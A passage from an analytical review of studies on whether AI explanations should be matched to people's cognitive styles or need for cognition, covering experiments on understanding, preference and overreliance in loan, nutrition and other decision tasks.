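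The pre-test by Riefle and colleagues was too small to show which of these views is right. They reported substantial differences in understanding between the styles, but only two or three intuitive people saw each type of explanation. The pre-test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the gap between rational and intuitive readers differed by about three standard deviations from one type of explanation to the other. Differences that large are very rare in psychology, so any pattern in the results was probably mostly noise.

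In *The Role of Cognitive Styles for Explainable AI*, Riefle, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) studied how rational and intuitive styles affected people's understanding of a model. They gave each of the 210 participants in the full experiment one type of explanation. They concluded that designers need to tailor explanations to people's cognitive styles.

That is the most direct support for fitting explanations to style, but an experiment of this size can detect only large interactions. If the 210 people were split equally among the three explanation types from the pre-test, each group would have 45 rational and 25 intuitive people. For 80% power, the gap between the styles would have to differ by about one standard deviation between two types. Using the original style scores instead of two categories would help, but each extra standard deviation of style would still have to improve understanding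 by about 0.47 of a standard deviation more with one type than with another.

Even a significant interaction would support tailoring explanations only if the best type of explanation differed between the groups. A second experiment with a few thousand people could settle whether it does. Riefle did this work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, whose list runs into 2026 but includes no later experiment by Riefle on the subject.

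### Who wants specific reasons?

Yanou Ramon and four colleagues had much larger samples, but they measured preference instead of understanding. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, they used choice-based conjoint analysis, a method from marketing. To learn what people value in a phone, a marketer can ask them to choose between phones that differ in price, screen and battery. After enough choices, a statistical model can estimate how much each attribute influenced their choices.

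Ramon and colleagues treated explanations as the products and varied three attributes: format, length and specificity. Each explanation was either a counterfactual or a ranking of important features. Some rankings listed only the features that supported the decision, while others also listed those that counted against it. An explanation had three or six features, which were either specific or general. For an advertisement, a specific feature might be a visit to fashionata.com, and the matching general feature would be an interest in fashion.

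Each question showed a counterfactual next to a ranking. One had three features and the other six, and one had specific features and the other general ones. The researchers varied the combinations across questions so they could separate the influence of explanation type, number of features and specificity.

The model gives each level of an attribute a score called a part-worth. The appeal U of an explanation is the sum of its three part-worths, and the probability that someone chooses explanation A over explanation B is

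P(A) = exp(U_A − U_B) / (1 + exp(U_A − U_B)).

For example, in the first study, the average part-worths for refused loans were 0.131 for a counterfactual, −0.461 for three features and 0.340 for specific features. A counterfactual with three specific features therefore has an appeal of 0.131 − 0.461 + 0.340 = 0.010. A one-sided ranking with six general features has an appeal of −0.030 + 0.461 − 0.340 = 0.091. The model predicts that a typical respondent would choose the counterfactual over the ranking 48% of the time, because having fewer features lowers its relative appeal slightly more than its format and specific features raise it.

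To study decision-making style, the researchers gave everyone the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and let each part-worth depend on the score. The coefficients on the score are interactions with the attributes. A main effect of the score would cancel out, because it would change the appeal of every option equally and choices depend only on differences in appeal.

Ramon and colleagues expected deliberative people to want more features, and more specific ones, in explanations, because marketing research had found that banner advertisements with detailed lists of product features worked better on such people. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 216 respondents in the first study and 960 in the second. In the first study, everyone judged explanations of both advertisements and refused loans. In the second, each person saw one of four kinds of loan decision.

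The last two columns below convert the coefficients into choice rates. They show how often a typical person with a CRT score one standard deviation below or above average would choose the specific explanation if the two explanations were otherwise the same.

| Decision | People | CRT coefficient for specific features (95% interval) | Low scorer | High scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 216 | 0.074 (−0.097 to 0.253) | 38% | 45% |
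| Refused loan, first study | the same 216 | 0.199 (0.042 to 0.358) | 57% | 75% |
| Small loan, approved | 241 | 0.175 (0.005 to 0.357) | 65% | 79% |
| Mortgage, approved | 242 | 0.362 (0.189 to 0.552) | 56% | 84% |
| Small loan, refused | 233 | 0.309 (0.151 to 0.487) | 59% | 83% |
| Mortgage, refused | 244 | 0.383 (0.205 to 0.575) | 64% | 89% |

The result for loans is convincing because it appeared in five separate groups of people, for large and small loans and for good and bad news. The model has 24 independent coefficients for the CRT across the six rows, so chance alone should produce about one whose interval excludes zero. It would hardly ever produce five for the same attribute, all with the same sign.

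The other half of the prediction failed. Respondents generally preferred six features to three, but CRT scores had no clear effect on that preference in any of the six cases. In four of the five loan groups, high scorers' preference was, if anything, slightly weaker. "Detail" therefore covers at least two things, how specific the reasons are and how many there are. Reflective people seem keener than others for a bank to tell them which payments they missed, but no keener to get six reasons instead of three.

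The failed prediction also helps to rule out the possibility that the first result arose only because high scorers paid more attention. Random clicking pulls every part-worth towards zero, so more attentive people should show a stronger version of every common preference, including the one for six features, but high scorers did not show this pattern.

It is less clear that reflection matters for loans but not for advertisements. Its coefficient is significant only for loans, but in the first study, where the same people judged both, the two coefficients differ by about one standard error. When the advertisements are compared with all five loan groups, the difference is about two standard errors, which is suggestive at best.

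### A preference that gets stronger but doesn't reverse

In every loan group, both low and high scorers would usually choose the specific explanation. In the first study, a person would have to score about 1.7 standard deviations below average to prefer the general one, which may be impossible on a test scored from 0 to 3. A bank that cares about customers' preferences should therefore give everyone specific reasons, although how much people want them clearly varies with their CRT score.

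The kind of decision had a larger effect. A typical respondent would choose the specific explanation 66% of the time for a refused loan but only 41% for an advertisement. Ramon and colleagues attribute this to how concretely people are thinking. Someone who has already applied for a loan is thinking about particular facts, while someone who sees an advertisement may have only a vague interest in the product. People may also dislike reading exactly which websites an advertiser knows about.

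People's preferred format depended on whether the loan was approved. A typical respondent would choose a counterfactual over a two-sided ranking only 14% of the time for an approved small loan, compared with 43% for a refused one. This makes sense because "with a lower income, you would not have got the loan" is of little use to someone who has the money. For approved small loans, low CRT scorers would choose the counterfactual 27% of the time and high scorers 7%. None of the other four loan groups showed an effect of CRT score on this preference, so this one could easily be chance.

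All these figures describe choices people made for an invented person. For example, the question about the advertisement began "If you were Vero". Ramon and colleagues argue that people's own tastes influence such answers, because people tend to assume that others share them. If so, the real link between reflection and preference may be stronger than estimated. But reflective respondents might also be better at imagining what a loan applicant needs, which would produce the same result without showing what reflective applicants themselves want.

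The CRT is also an imperfect measure of decision-making style. Ramon and colleagues acknowledge the criticisms that it overlaps too much with numerical ability and that some panel members know the questions. Its single score can't show that someone both deliberates and relies on hunches.

### Explanation fiends and foes

An earlier series of consumer studies did find a reversal. In *Explanation Fiends and Foes*, Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues (2013) studied explanations of how new products work. People with high CRT scores ("fiends") wanted a detailed account of the mechanism. People with low scores ("foes") felt they understood less after a detailed explanation than after a rough one, and liked the product less.

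Most people think they know how a familiar device works until they have to explain it. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that a rough explanation leaves this illusion intact, while a detailed one shows people how much they don't know. After trying to explain a product themselves, foes became less willing to pay for it, but fiends became more willing.

These results and the conjoint results are compatible. A detailed account of a mechanism adds steps that the reader has to connect, whereas a specific feature such as "you missed payments in March and July" is no harder to follow than a general one such as "you have a poor payment record". For loans, specific features may even be easier because applicants recognise them from their own lives. The attribute closest to mechanistic detail in the conjoint studies is the number of features, for which the CRT made no clear difference. But listing three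 more features doesn't explain how a model combines them. To find out who likes and who dislikes mechanistic detail in explanations of machine learning, researchers would have to vary how much an explanation reveals about the model's workings.

The foes' reaction also shows why people's preference for an explanation is a poor guide to its value. Someone who feels less sure after reading a detailed explanation may have correctly learned that the model is more complicated than they thought. If a lender gave foes only rough explanations, they would feel better informed without necessarily having learned more.

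In *Effects of Interactivity and Presentation on Review-Based Explanations for Recommendations*, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021) tested a system that recommended hotels and explained its recommendations using guests' reviews. People rated the system better when they could explore the explanations interactively, and how rational their decision-making style was also influenced their ratings. This influence alone doesn't support tailoring explanations to style, since rational people may just appreciate any explanation more.

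### Words and pictures

Researchers use "cognitive style" for several unrelated traits, so a study with the term in its summary may not be about rational and intuitive people. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that cognitive style affected how people made decisions with different kinds of explanation. The study looked at whether people handle text better (a verbal style) or learn better from images (a visual style), and a rational person could have either.

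The 136 participants identified bird species from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. Some received explanations in words and others pictures of similar birds. Everyone saw both correct and incorrect explanations. An explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right, for instance if it describes a marking that belongs to another species. A bird-watcher who is better with text might not notice that the example pictures don't match.

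Spitzer and colleagues found that incorrect explanations affected both how people relied on the advice and how well they and the AI performed together. These outcomes are a more demanding test than a preference rating. The experiment also supports the idea that people differ in which explanations they can use. But it provides little evidence about which feature of the explanations mattered, because the pictures, unlike the texts, were also examples. If visual people did better with the pictures, they might have benefited from seeing images or from having cases to compare.

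### Having an intuition about a case

An intuitive style is also different from having an intuition. Lee may score as thoroughly rational on a questionnaire and still feel certain, after 20 years of lending, that a particular applicant will repay, while a newcomer with an intuitive style may have no feeling about the same applicant. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) studies intuition in the second sense, as the beliefs and rules of thumb that people bring to a decision.

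In the study, 26 people thought aloud while deciding either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions an online biography described. Each person judged 16 cases alone and then again with the AI's predictions. Half of the predictions came with a feature-based explanation, such as a bar chart or highlighted words. The other half came with the two most similar cases from the training data, along with the AI's predictions for them and the right answers. The AI was wrong in six of the 16 cases, far more often than normal, so that the researchers could see whether people noticed.

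Participants used three kinds of intuition to overrule the AI. The first was a strong feeling about the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. The second was a belief about the features, for example that age should count more than education. The third was a sense of when the AI was likely to fail.

People who felt strongly about a case often decided quickly, sometimes without checking the explanation. Those with only a weak feeling studied the explanation more closely and tended to accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong. The same person could do both within a few minutes, so a style score, which stays the same from case to case, can't reflect this change.

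Feature-based explanations didn't improve decisions compared with working alone, and they increased overreliance. Examples reduced overreliance, and people who used them did better than either people or the AI alone. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the display, because highlighted words drew attention away from the biography. One participant described scanning the colours instead of reading. With examples, people could form their own opinion of the case first, and could also see when the AI had been wrong about someone similar.

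Those benefits don't depend on having an intuitive style. Of the 26 participants, 19 had graduate degrees, and about the same number either often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts. Under the matching hypothesis, we would expect such a group to include many rational people and therefore to do better with feature-based explanations. Participants also had to think to use the examples, since someone who just copied the answer from the most similar case would have been right 63% of the time for income and 60% for professions.

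This evidence against the matching hypothesis is indirect because Chen and colleagues didn't measure decision-making style, and well-educated people can also be intuitive. The sample was small, and each person saw only three wrong predictions with each type of explanation. Thinking aloud may also have made people examine the explanations more carefully than they otherwise would have.

Examples don't always reduce overreliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), where "style" means the type of explanation, reports that people who were wrong at first switched to correct AI advice more often with examples than with feature-based explanations, by somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9%. But people who were right at first resisted wrong advice less often with examples than with no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. Examples seem to have made people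 more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

The paper also divides participants by ability at the task. Compared with feature-based explanations, examples increased the use of correct advice among high-ability participants but had no significant effect among low-ability ones. The effect in the high-ability group was weak, so it may not differ between the two groups.

### Gist and exact figures

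Fuzzy-trace theory explains differently who benefits from numbers. According to the theory, people store information in several forms at once. The verbatim form is the exact detail, such as Dana's 58%, and the gist is what that detail means to the reader. The simplest gist sorts things into categories ("not enough to get the loan"), and a more precise one puts them in order ("the missed payments hurt more than the debts").

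In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) applied this theory to the output of machine-learning systems. They point out that an exact score means little without background knowledge. An accuracy score of 0.66 might be excellent on a hard problem but useless on an easy one. Gist includes that knowledge, so relying on gist isn't necessarily lazy. Lee's summary of an application as "good income, careless with cards" is a gist and may be more useful than the figures.

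On this account, rational and intuitive people both need the gist. How well they can also use the exact figures depends on their ability with numbers and their willingness to think hard. In an invented example, one applicant, Nina, decides everything carefully but struggles with percentages, while another, Omar, follows hunches but is good at arithmetic. According to the matching hypothesis, Nina should get the feature-importance figures. Fuzzy-trace theory suggests that Omar could use them better, and that Nina would learn more from a sentence listing the reasons in order of importance.

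Researchers could test the two accounts against each other by giving people the same reasons either with exact points or in ordered words:

Y = b0 + b1X + b2R + b3N + b4XR + b5XN.

Y is the score on a test of understanding, X is 1 for exact points and 0 for words, R is the rational-style score and N is a score for numerical ability. If style determines who benefits from exact points, b4 should be positive. If numerical ability does, b5 should be positive and b4 close to zero. The test should include only questions that readers can answer from either version, such as which reason mattered most.

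Gleaves and colleagues ran a less direct test. They recruited 86 people to try four systems that build machine-learning models automatically. Only 43 finished at least one evaluation, and 38 of those also completed the questionnaires about themselves. More than half of the 38 already used machine-learning tools, so the group wasn't typical of lay people.

The researchers used factor analysis to group the evaluation questions. Being able to make sense of a result was largely separate from being able to say how the system had produced it (the two correlated at .33). In a second factor analysis, the CRT and two numeracy tests loaded almost equally on one factor (.80, .79 and .78). Gleaves and colleagues call this factor metacognition, the habit of checking one's own thinking, but it could just as well be called skill with numbers.

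People who scored one unit higher on that factor rated their ability to make sense of the results 0.53 units higher (95% interval roughly 0.1 to 1.0). No trait significantly predicted whether people felt able to explain how the system had reached its results. This fits the theory's distinction between understanding what an output means and knowing how it was produced.

This is weak support, however. A factor analysis of 39 questions with 43 people is unstable, and a stepwise procedure chose the predictors, which tends to make the ones it keeps look more significant than they are. The study also measured perceived understanding, so people who are good with numbers may be better at interpreting the output or just more confident about it.

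Part of their interpretation also conflicts with their results. They had predicted that need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, would help people make sense of the output, and their discussion counts it among the metacognitive traits. But in the factor analysis, it grouped with extraversion and conscientiousness, and that factor didn't predict sense-making. The data therefore link understanding to the ability to use numbers, but not to need for cognition.

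The main limitation is that the researchers didn't vary whether people got figures or a summary, so the study can't show who should get which. They also had too few people to test several of the interactions that the theory implies. Fuzzy-trace theory remains a serious rival because it can also explain the conjoint results. If the specific loan features contained more figures than the general ones, people with high CRT scores may have preferred the specific ones because they could use the figures. The link with the CRT was weaker in the advertising questions, where the specific features were website names, which require no arithmetic.

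### Tests of whether the best explanation depends on the person

The tests use different traits and different outcomes, so their results can't be combined into one answer. In the table, an interaction means that the effect of an explanation's type or content varied with the trait.

| Test | Sample | Trait and instrument | Outcome | Interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riefle and colleagues, 2022 pre-test | 30 | Rational or intuitive, by the higher questionnaire score | Perceived and measured understanding | Too few people to tell |
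| Riefle and colleagues, 2024 experiment | 210 | Rational and intuitive styles | Understanding of the model | Reported differences led them to recommend tailoring |
| Ramon and colleagues, advertisements | 216 | CRT | Choice for an invented person | None clear |
| Ramon and colleagues, loans | 216 and 960 | CRT | Choice for an invented person | Yes for specific features, without a reversal; no for the number of features |
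| Fernbach and colleagues | Consumers in several studies | CRT | Felt understanding and liking for a product | Yes, with a reversal |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 136 | Verbal and visual styles | Reliance and joint performance | Yes, but not for rational and intuitive styles |
| Chen and colleagues | 26 | None; intuitions about each case | Accuracy and overreliance | Not tested |
| Gleaves and colleagues | 38 | CRT and numeracy tests combined | Perceived understanding | Not tested for types of explanation |

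## Do people who enjoy thinking use explanations better?

Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, should matter for explanations because an explanation helps only someone who works through it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 Americans answered hard factual questions with a language model's help. One question asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers had the model argue, wrongly, that they do, and its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Those figures make Brazil's share about half, so anyone who did the division would have caught the mistake. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People still gave the model's answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared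 with 83% when it was consistent.

Participants also differed greatly in how much they checked the answers. In the four tasks where answers came with links to sources, 189 of the 308 people never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in every task. If need for cognition predicts who checks, people who score high on it should benefit more from explanations.

People who enjoy analysis could also gain less from an explanation, because they may have already done the analysis themselves. Suppose Lee, the loan officer, enjoys analysis and spots the decisive facts in 80% of applications without help, while a colleague called Ray spots them in 40%. If an explanation states those facts plainly enough that both officers reach 90%, Lee gains 10 points and Ray gains 50. Now suppose the explanations take work to understand, and Lee works through 80% of them but Ray only 20%. Lee then finds the facts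 in 80% of the 20% of applications where Lee would have missed them, a gain of 16 points. Ray finds them in 20% of the 60% where Ray would have missed them, a gain of 12. Which of them gains more depends on how much work the explanation leaves to the reader.

### Making people think before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 American online workers to make meals healthier. For each photo of a plate of food, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose both ingredients from about ten options each. A simulated AI suggested a swap and was right on three quarters of the questions. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour match for its four best replacements. Whenever the AI was wrong,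 its list left out the main source of carbohydrates, so people could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photo.

In the two ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once. One of these designs also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three other designs used "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick judgements. People had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The researchers split participants at the median score on a four-item need for cognition scale. The percentages below cover only the questions the AI got wrong, and the ratings run from 1 to 5.

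| | High group, ordinary | High group, forcing | Low group, ordinary | Low group, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Removed the AI's wrong choice | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Got the whole swap right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Trust in the suggestions | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would like to use it often | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

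With ordinary explanations, people who enjoy thinking were no better than others at finding the right ingredient when the AI had missed it. Both groups did far worse than people without the AI, who found it 49% of the time on the same questions.

The high group even accepted the AI's wrong choice more often. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites this experiment as evidence that people low in need for cognition are more likely to overrely, but the figures for ordinary explanations suggest the opposite. This doesn't mean the low group was more critical, because its members more often removed a third ingredient that was also wrong, and they often ignored good advice too. The published averages imply that, with ordinary explanations, the high group removed the right ingredient about 85% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 57% for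 the low group.

Some people in the low group may not have been paying attention. The researchers excluded 49 people who, in more than 55% of questions, chose to remove something that wasn't on the plate, so someone who did that in half the questions stayed in. Careless answers would make the low group look worse at using advice even if need for cognition had no effect.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing helped the high group more. It raised the share of fully correct swaps by a statistically significant 9 points in the high group and a non-significant 3 points in the low group. But the researchers didn't test whether the two effects differ. Calculated from their test statistics, the 6-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two. For removing the right ingredient, the gains were 21 and 17 points, a gap of only half a standard error. Forcing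 clearly helped both groups notice the AI's mistakes, but it's unclear whether it helped one group more.

The groups differed more clearly in their ratings. Forcing lowered the high group's wish to use the system by 0.31 points and raised the low group's by 0.13, a gap of about two standard errors. Perhaps the people who say they enjoy thinking felt they would have thought anyway, and saw the button or the delay as an obstacle. The low group found the task more demanding overall (3.10 against 2.62).

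If people must press a button to see an explanation, some may also never see one. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) found in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that people low in need for cognition rarely asked for help that was available on demand, while those high in need for cognition were more than twice as keen to see it.

### Explanations without an answer

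Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, went further and removed the recommendation. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrates. Each nutritional fact, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat, mattered in three questions: one to test what people already knew, one with help, and one to test what they had learned. The researchers scored learning as a share of the possible improvement,

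c = (after − before) / (1 − before),

so someone who rises from 50% to 75% scores 0.5. If the score falls, the formula divides by the starting score instead.

The study tested three ways of giving help. All participants also answered some questions without help and were told only "correct" or "not quite" afterwards. The last column shows how much they learned from those questions.

| Help | People | Gain while helped | Learning | Learning without help |
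|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved the immediate decision, but people learned from the AI only when it gave an explanation and no recommendation. A replication with new participants (the paper gives their number as both 270 and 300) confirmed this. This is probably because people given only an explanation, such as "avocados are a significant source of fat", have to look for the avocado before they can choose a meal, while people who also get a recommendation can skip that step.

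The researchers then pooled both samples and compared 207 people high in need for cognition with 229 people low in it. With the explanation alone, the high group scored 0.39 for learning and the low group 0.26 (p = .02). The groups didn't differ significantly when they got no help or when they got the same explanation after answering. This fits the idea that people who enjoy thinking gain more when an explanation leaves them work to do.

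The effect is small, though (a correlation of about .11). If the high group was also slightly ahead in the other two conditions, its lead with the explanation alone was only about 1.2 standard errors larger than its lead there, so this interaction is uncertain too. The low group's score is well above the 0.14 that people averaged without help, so explanations without recommendations probably helped both groups learn. The experiment can't show whether these explanations also reduce overreliance, because the simulated AI was always right.

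### No difference among people judging loans

Cau and Spano tested need for cognition in their loan experiment, where the AI's advice and one of four styles of explanation appeared immediately. They measured it with six items and split the 288 participants at the median of 3.5 out of 5, into a low group of 143 and a high group of 145. They expected the high group to decide more accurately and find the task easier, but found neither effect.

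The log-odds of a correct decision were 0.03 higher in the high group (standard error 0.10, p = .78), with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.23. For someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, that interval corresponds to an accuracy between 56% and 65%, which rules out a large difference. The two groups also gave nearly the same ratings of difficulty on a seven-point scale (a difference of −0.08, p = .47). Using people's original scores instead of the two groups didn't change either result.

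But this test only compares the two groups' averages. Some styles could help the high group more and others the low group, and those effects could cancel out. The experiment was also too small to find them. Only about 24 people from each group saw each style, and each person made eight decisions. Even if every decision were independent, the gap between the groups would have to differ by about 20 percentage points from one style to another for the study to detect the difference reliably.

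The participants also ranked what had mattered to their decisions. Both groups put the facts about the applicant first, the explanation second and the AI's prediction last. Cau and Spano had predicted that people who don't enjoy thinking would rank the AI's prediction and its confidence above the explanation, but by their own account these people weren't skipping the explanations.

Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people received AI advice on hard mazes. It also found no sign that need for cognition changed the effect of explanations on overreliance. In an experiment of their own on job applications, Cau and Spano found no difference between people with high and low need for cognition, even though participants had to ask for the explanations.

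### Signs that the low group gains more

A study of music recommendations by Millecamp and colleagues (2019) supports the opposite prediction. People made a playlist with a recommender's help, and Cau and Spano report that explanations raised the confidence of people low in need for cognition and lowered the confidence of people high in it. This doesn't show whether explanations improved people's choices, because a playlist has no right answer to check against. A follow-up in 2020 found no effect of the trait on how people perceived explanations. The results may differ because people had to open the explanations themselves in the first study, while the second always showed them.

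The other study, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), measured overreliance. It reanalysed data from the pair's loan and job experiments, comparing feature-importance explanations with a mixed group of "model-centric" ones, which included the rules from the loan task. When the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence, feature-importance explanations cut how often the low group copied its mistake from about 28% to 11%, but raised it from 17% to about 24% in the high group.

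This is a full reversal, the kind of result needed to justify tailoring explanations. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking engaged so closely with the feature contributions that they persuaded themselves the AI's answer was right. But the result is fragile. It rests on 133 decisions and a p-value of .041, and the paper describes the trait measure variously as a median split, a standardised score and the two "tails" of the distribution. Coding the same data differently could easily have given a p-value above .05, so the interaction should count as a hypothesis to test in a larger experiment.

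### Attitudes to machine learning

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 American online workers to judge the fairness of a model's predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. Each person judged the predictions for six defendants and saw one of four types of explanation. One type described how the model weighed each factor, and another showed which changes to the defendant's details, including race, would have reversed the prediction.

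Need for cognition made no difference to the fairness ratings, so the researchers dropped it from their statistical model. People who already approved of using machine learning in decisions rated the predictions as fairer (p < .001). Explanations of the whole model seemed to widen that gap, although this interaction was only marginal (p = .07). Explanations that revealed the effect of race lowered the ratings mainly among people who considered race an unfair factor.

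Dodge and colleagues cautiously conclude that attitudes may matter more than cognitive style, but their comparison favoured attitudes. They measured attitudes with ratings such as "unethical" to "ethical", which are close to the fairness question itself, and collected them after people had judged the defendants, so the explanations could have influenced the answers. They measured need for cognition with only four items and give no statistic for it. With 20 people in each combination of explanation type and model, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of need for cognition. Still, a bank that wants to know whether Dana will think a refusal fair would probably learn more from Dana's opinion of automated lending than from a question about puzzles.

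### Explanations written by language models

Recent experiments use language models, which can explain any answer fluently, including a wrong one. *Graphionale* (2026) compared a model's reasoning written as ordinary text with the same kind of reasoning drawn as a graph. It tested directly whether the effect of the format depended on need for cognition, which the nutrition studies did not, and it used people's full range of scores. Need for cognition changed how well each format helped people match their trust to the model's correctness, but it did not reliably change how the format affected their ratings.

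When participants were split at the median score for need for cognition, graphs reduced misplaced trust on verbal reasoning problems in the high group (p = .024) and may have helped them correct the model's errors (p = .052). The low group did about equally well with both formats. The high group also rated the graphs almost a full point lower for usability and satisfaction, although the analysis of full need-for-cognition scores doesn't confirm that this differed between groups. On visual problems, graphs made trust less accurate in both groups, so a designer choosing a format would need to know the kind of problem as well as the reader's score.

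*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people higher in need for cognition were less likely to let a language model answer for them, and did better when they later worked without it. Some people also received feedback meant to make them reflect on how they were using the model, but need for cognition didn't significantly change the feedback's effect.

### Why the results disagree

One likely reason is that effort helps a lot in some tasks and hardly at all in others. Lee, from the earlier example, works through 80% of explanations, and Ray works through 20%. If 60% of people who look closely find an easy mistake, such as bread missing from a list of ingredients, Lee catches 48% of such mistakes and Ray 12%. For a mistake hidden in a set of feature contributions, the share who find it might be only 5%, in which case Lee catches 4% and Ray 1%. An experiment with one mistake per person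 would need about 20 people like Lee and 20 like Ray to detect the first gap, but over 400 of each to detect the second.

The loan task was probably closer to the second case. Participants had to weigh eleven facts about each applicant, and they rated their loan-approval experience at 1.8 out of 5. A bar for credit history shows how much the model relied on it, but not whether it should have. Cau and Spano likewise suggest that differences between the groups disappear as tasks get harder. This would also explain the result for mazes, but not the result for ordinary explanations in the meal task. There, people who enjoy thinking missed a visible mistake, apparently because they saw no reason to check.

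Pay may also help explain why the results differ. Cau and Spano paid a bonus of 12 pence for every correct loan decision, while Buçinca and colleagues paid one only to the top performer in each batch. People who don't enjoy thinking may still do it for pay, which would narrow the gap between them and people who do. Cau and Spano also kept only people who passed all five attention checks, which should have removed many careless participants. If carelessness produced much of the gap in the meal task, a stricter filter could make it disappear. Comparing two experiments that differ in so many ways can't separate these explanations, but a single study could test the effect of pay by assigning the bonus at random.

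Need for cognition measures motivation, but people who enjoy thinking may also be better at it. The high group's better performance on the meals could reflect knowledge of food or general ability. Gajos and Mamykina partly avoided this problem by measuring each person's improvement from their own starting point. Their high group also had no significant lead when everyone got the explanation as feedback, which suggests that its members weren't simply faster learners. A test of ability alongside the questionnaire would be a better check.

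Short questionnaires and splitting people into groups add more noise. Gajos and Mamykina counted scores above 3.25 as high, while the loan study used a cutoff of 3.5, so a person who scored 3.4 could be "high" in one study and "low" in the other. But the loan study also found no effect when it used full scores, so the split can't be the only reason it found none.

The participants also limit what these studies can show about people at work. Most were paid online workers, and many of those who tested the explanation-only design were unpaid volunteers on a website where people take tests to see how they compare with others. People who hate mental effort probably don't volunteer for nutrition quizzes, and a narrow range of scores makes a trait's effect harder to detect. Lee handles loans every day and can't choose only the interesting ones, so the difference between Lee and Ray at work could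 be larger than these samples suggest. But training and responsibility for mistakes could make it smaller.

### Which explanations helped?

For learning, the data favour an explanation without a recommendation, whatever the reader's need for cognition. For catching the AI's mistakes, they favour a design that makes people think before they accept its advice, but this has a cost. The averages from the meal study imply that forcing raised the share of people who removed the right ingredient by 19 points when the AI was wrong, and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If p is the share of questions on which the AI is right, the gain and the loss balance when

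19(1 − p) = 5p,

which gives p ≈ 0.79. The AI in the study was right 75% of the time, so forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy unless the mistakes that people catch matter more than the good advice they reject.

In the loan experiment, counterfactuals looked the most promising of the four explanation styles, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Their overall effect on accuracy (p = .015) missed the .01 threshold Cau and Spano had set, and direct comparisons between the conditions found no significant differences. A later analysis suggests that almost all of the benefit came from loans on which the AI was wrong. For those loans, a list of small changes that would reverse the decision may have shown people how close it was.

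A bank that wanted to give Lee explanations without recommendations would also have to choose the type of explanation carefully. Gajos and Mamykina used short statements of a fact that separates two options, and they warn that the design may work less well with other kinds of explanation. Dana's feature-importance figures add up to the prediction, so Lee could work out a hidden 58% by adding them. Lee would still have to make the decision if the explanation were "Two missed payments in the past year, but no default on any loan".

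## What happens to explanations when people lack time or mental capacity?

Most of the experiments described so far let people read at their own pace. At work, Lee may have three minutes for each application and a phone that keeps ringing. Lee might ignore the explanation because checking it takes too much effort, in which case it neither helps nor harms. Or Lee might notice only that the system has given reasons, take that as a sign of competence, and accept the advice more readily than without an explanation.

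### Is the explanation worth checking?

Researchers often treat overreliance as a bias that people can't help. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that it is largely a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain by it. The paper makes this argument in words, but it comes down to a simple inequality. Lee will check the advice if

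edB > c,

where e is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, B is the value of avoiding the mistake, and c is the cost of checking.

An explanation can make checking worthwhile by lowering c or raising d. Suppose that the bank's model is wrong for 20% of applicants, that checking would reveal three-quarters of its mistakes, and that avoiding a mistake is worth an hour of effort to Lee. Checking an application is then worth up to 0.2 × 0.75 × 60 = 9 minutes of effort. On a quiet day, checking from scratch takes 8 minutes of effort, and an explanation halves that. When Lee is busy, each minute spent checking counts for more because other work is waiting.

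| Lee's day | Cost without explanation | Cost with explanation | What the explanation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 8 | 4 | It saves effort, but Lee would have checked anyway |
| Busy (each minute costs double) | 16 | 8 | Lee checks only if there is an explanation |
| Frantic (each minute costs triple) | 24 | 12 | Nothing, because Lee doesn't check |

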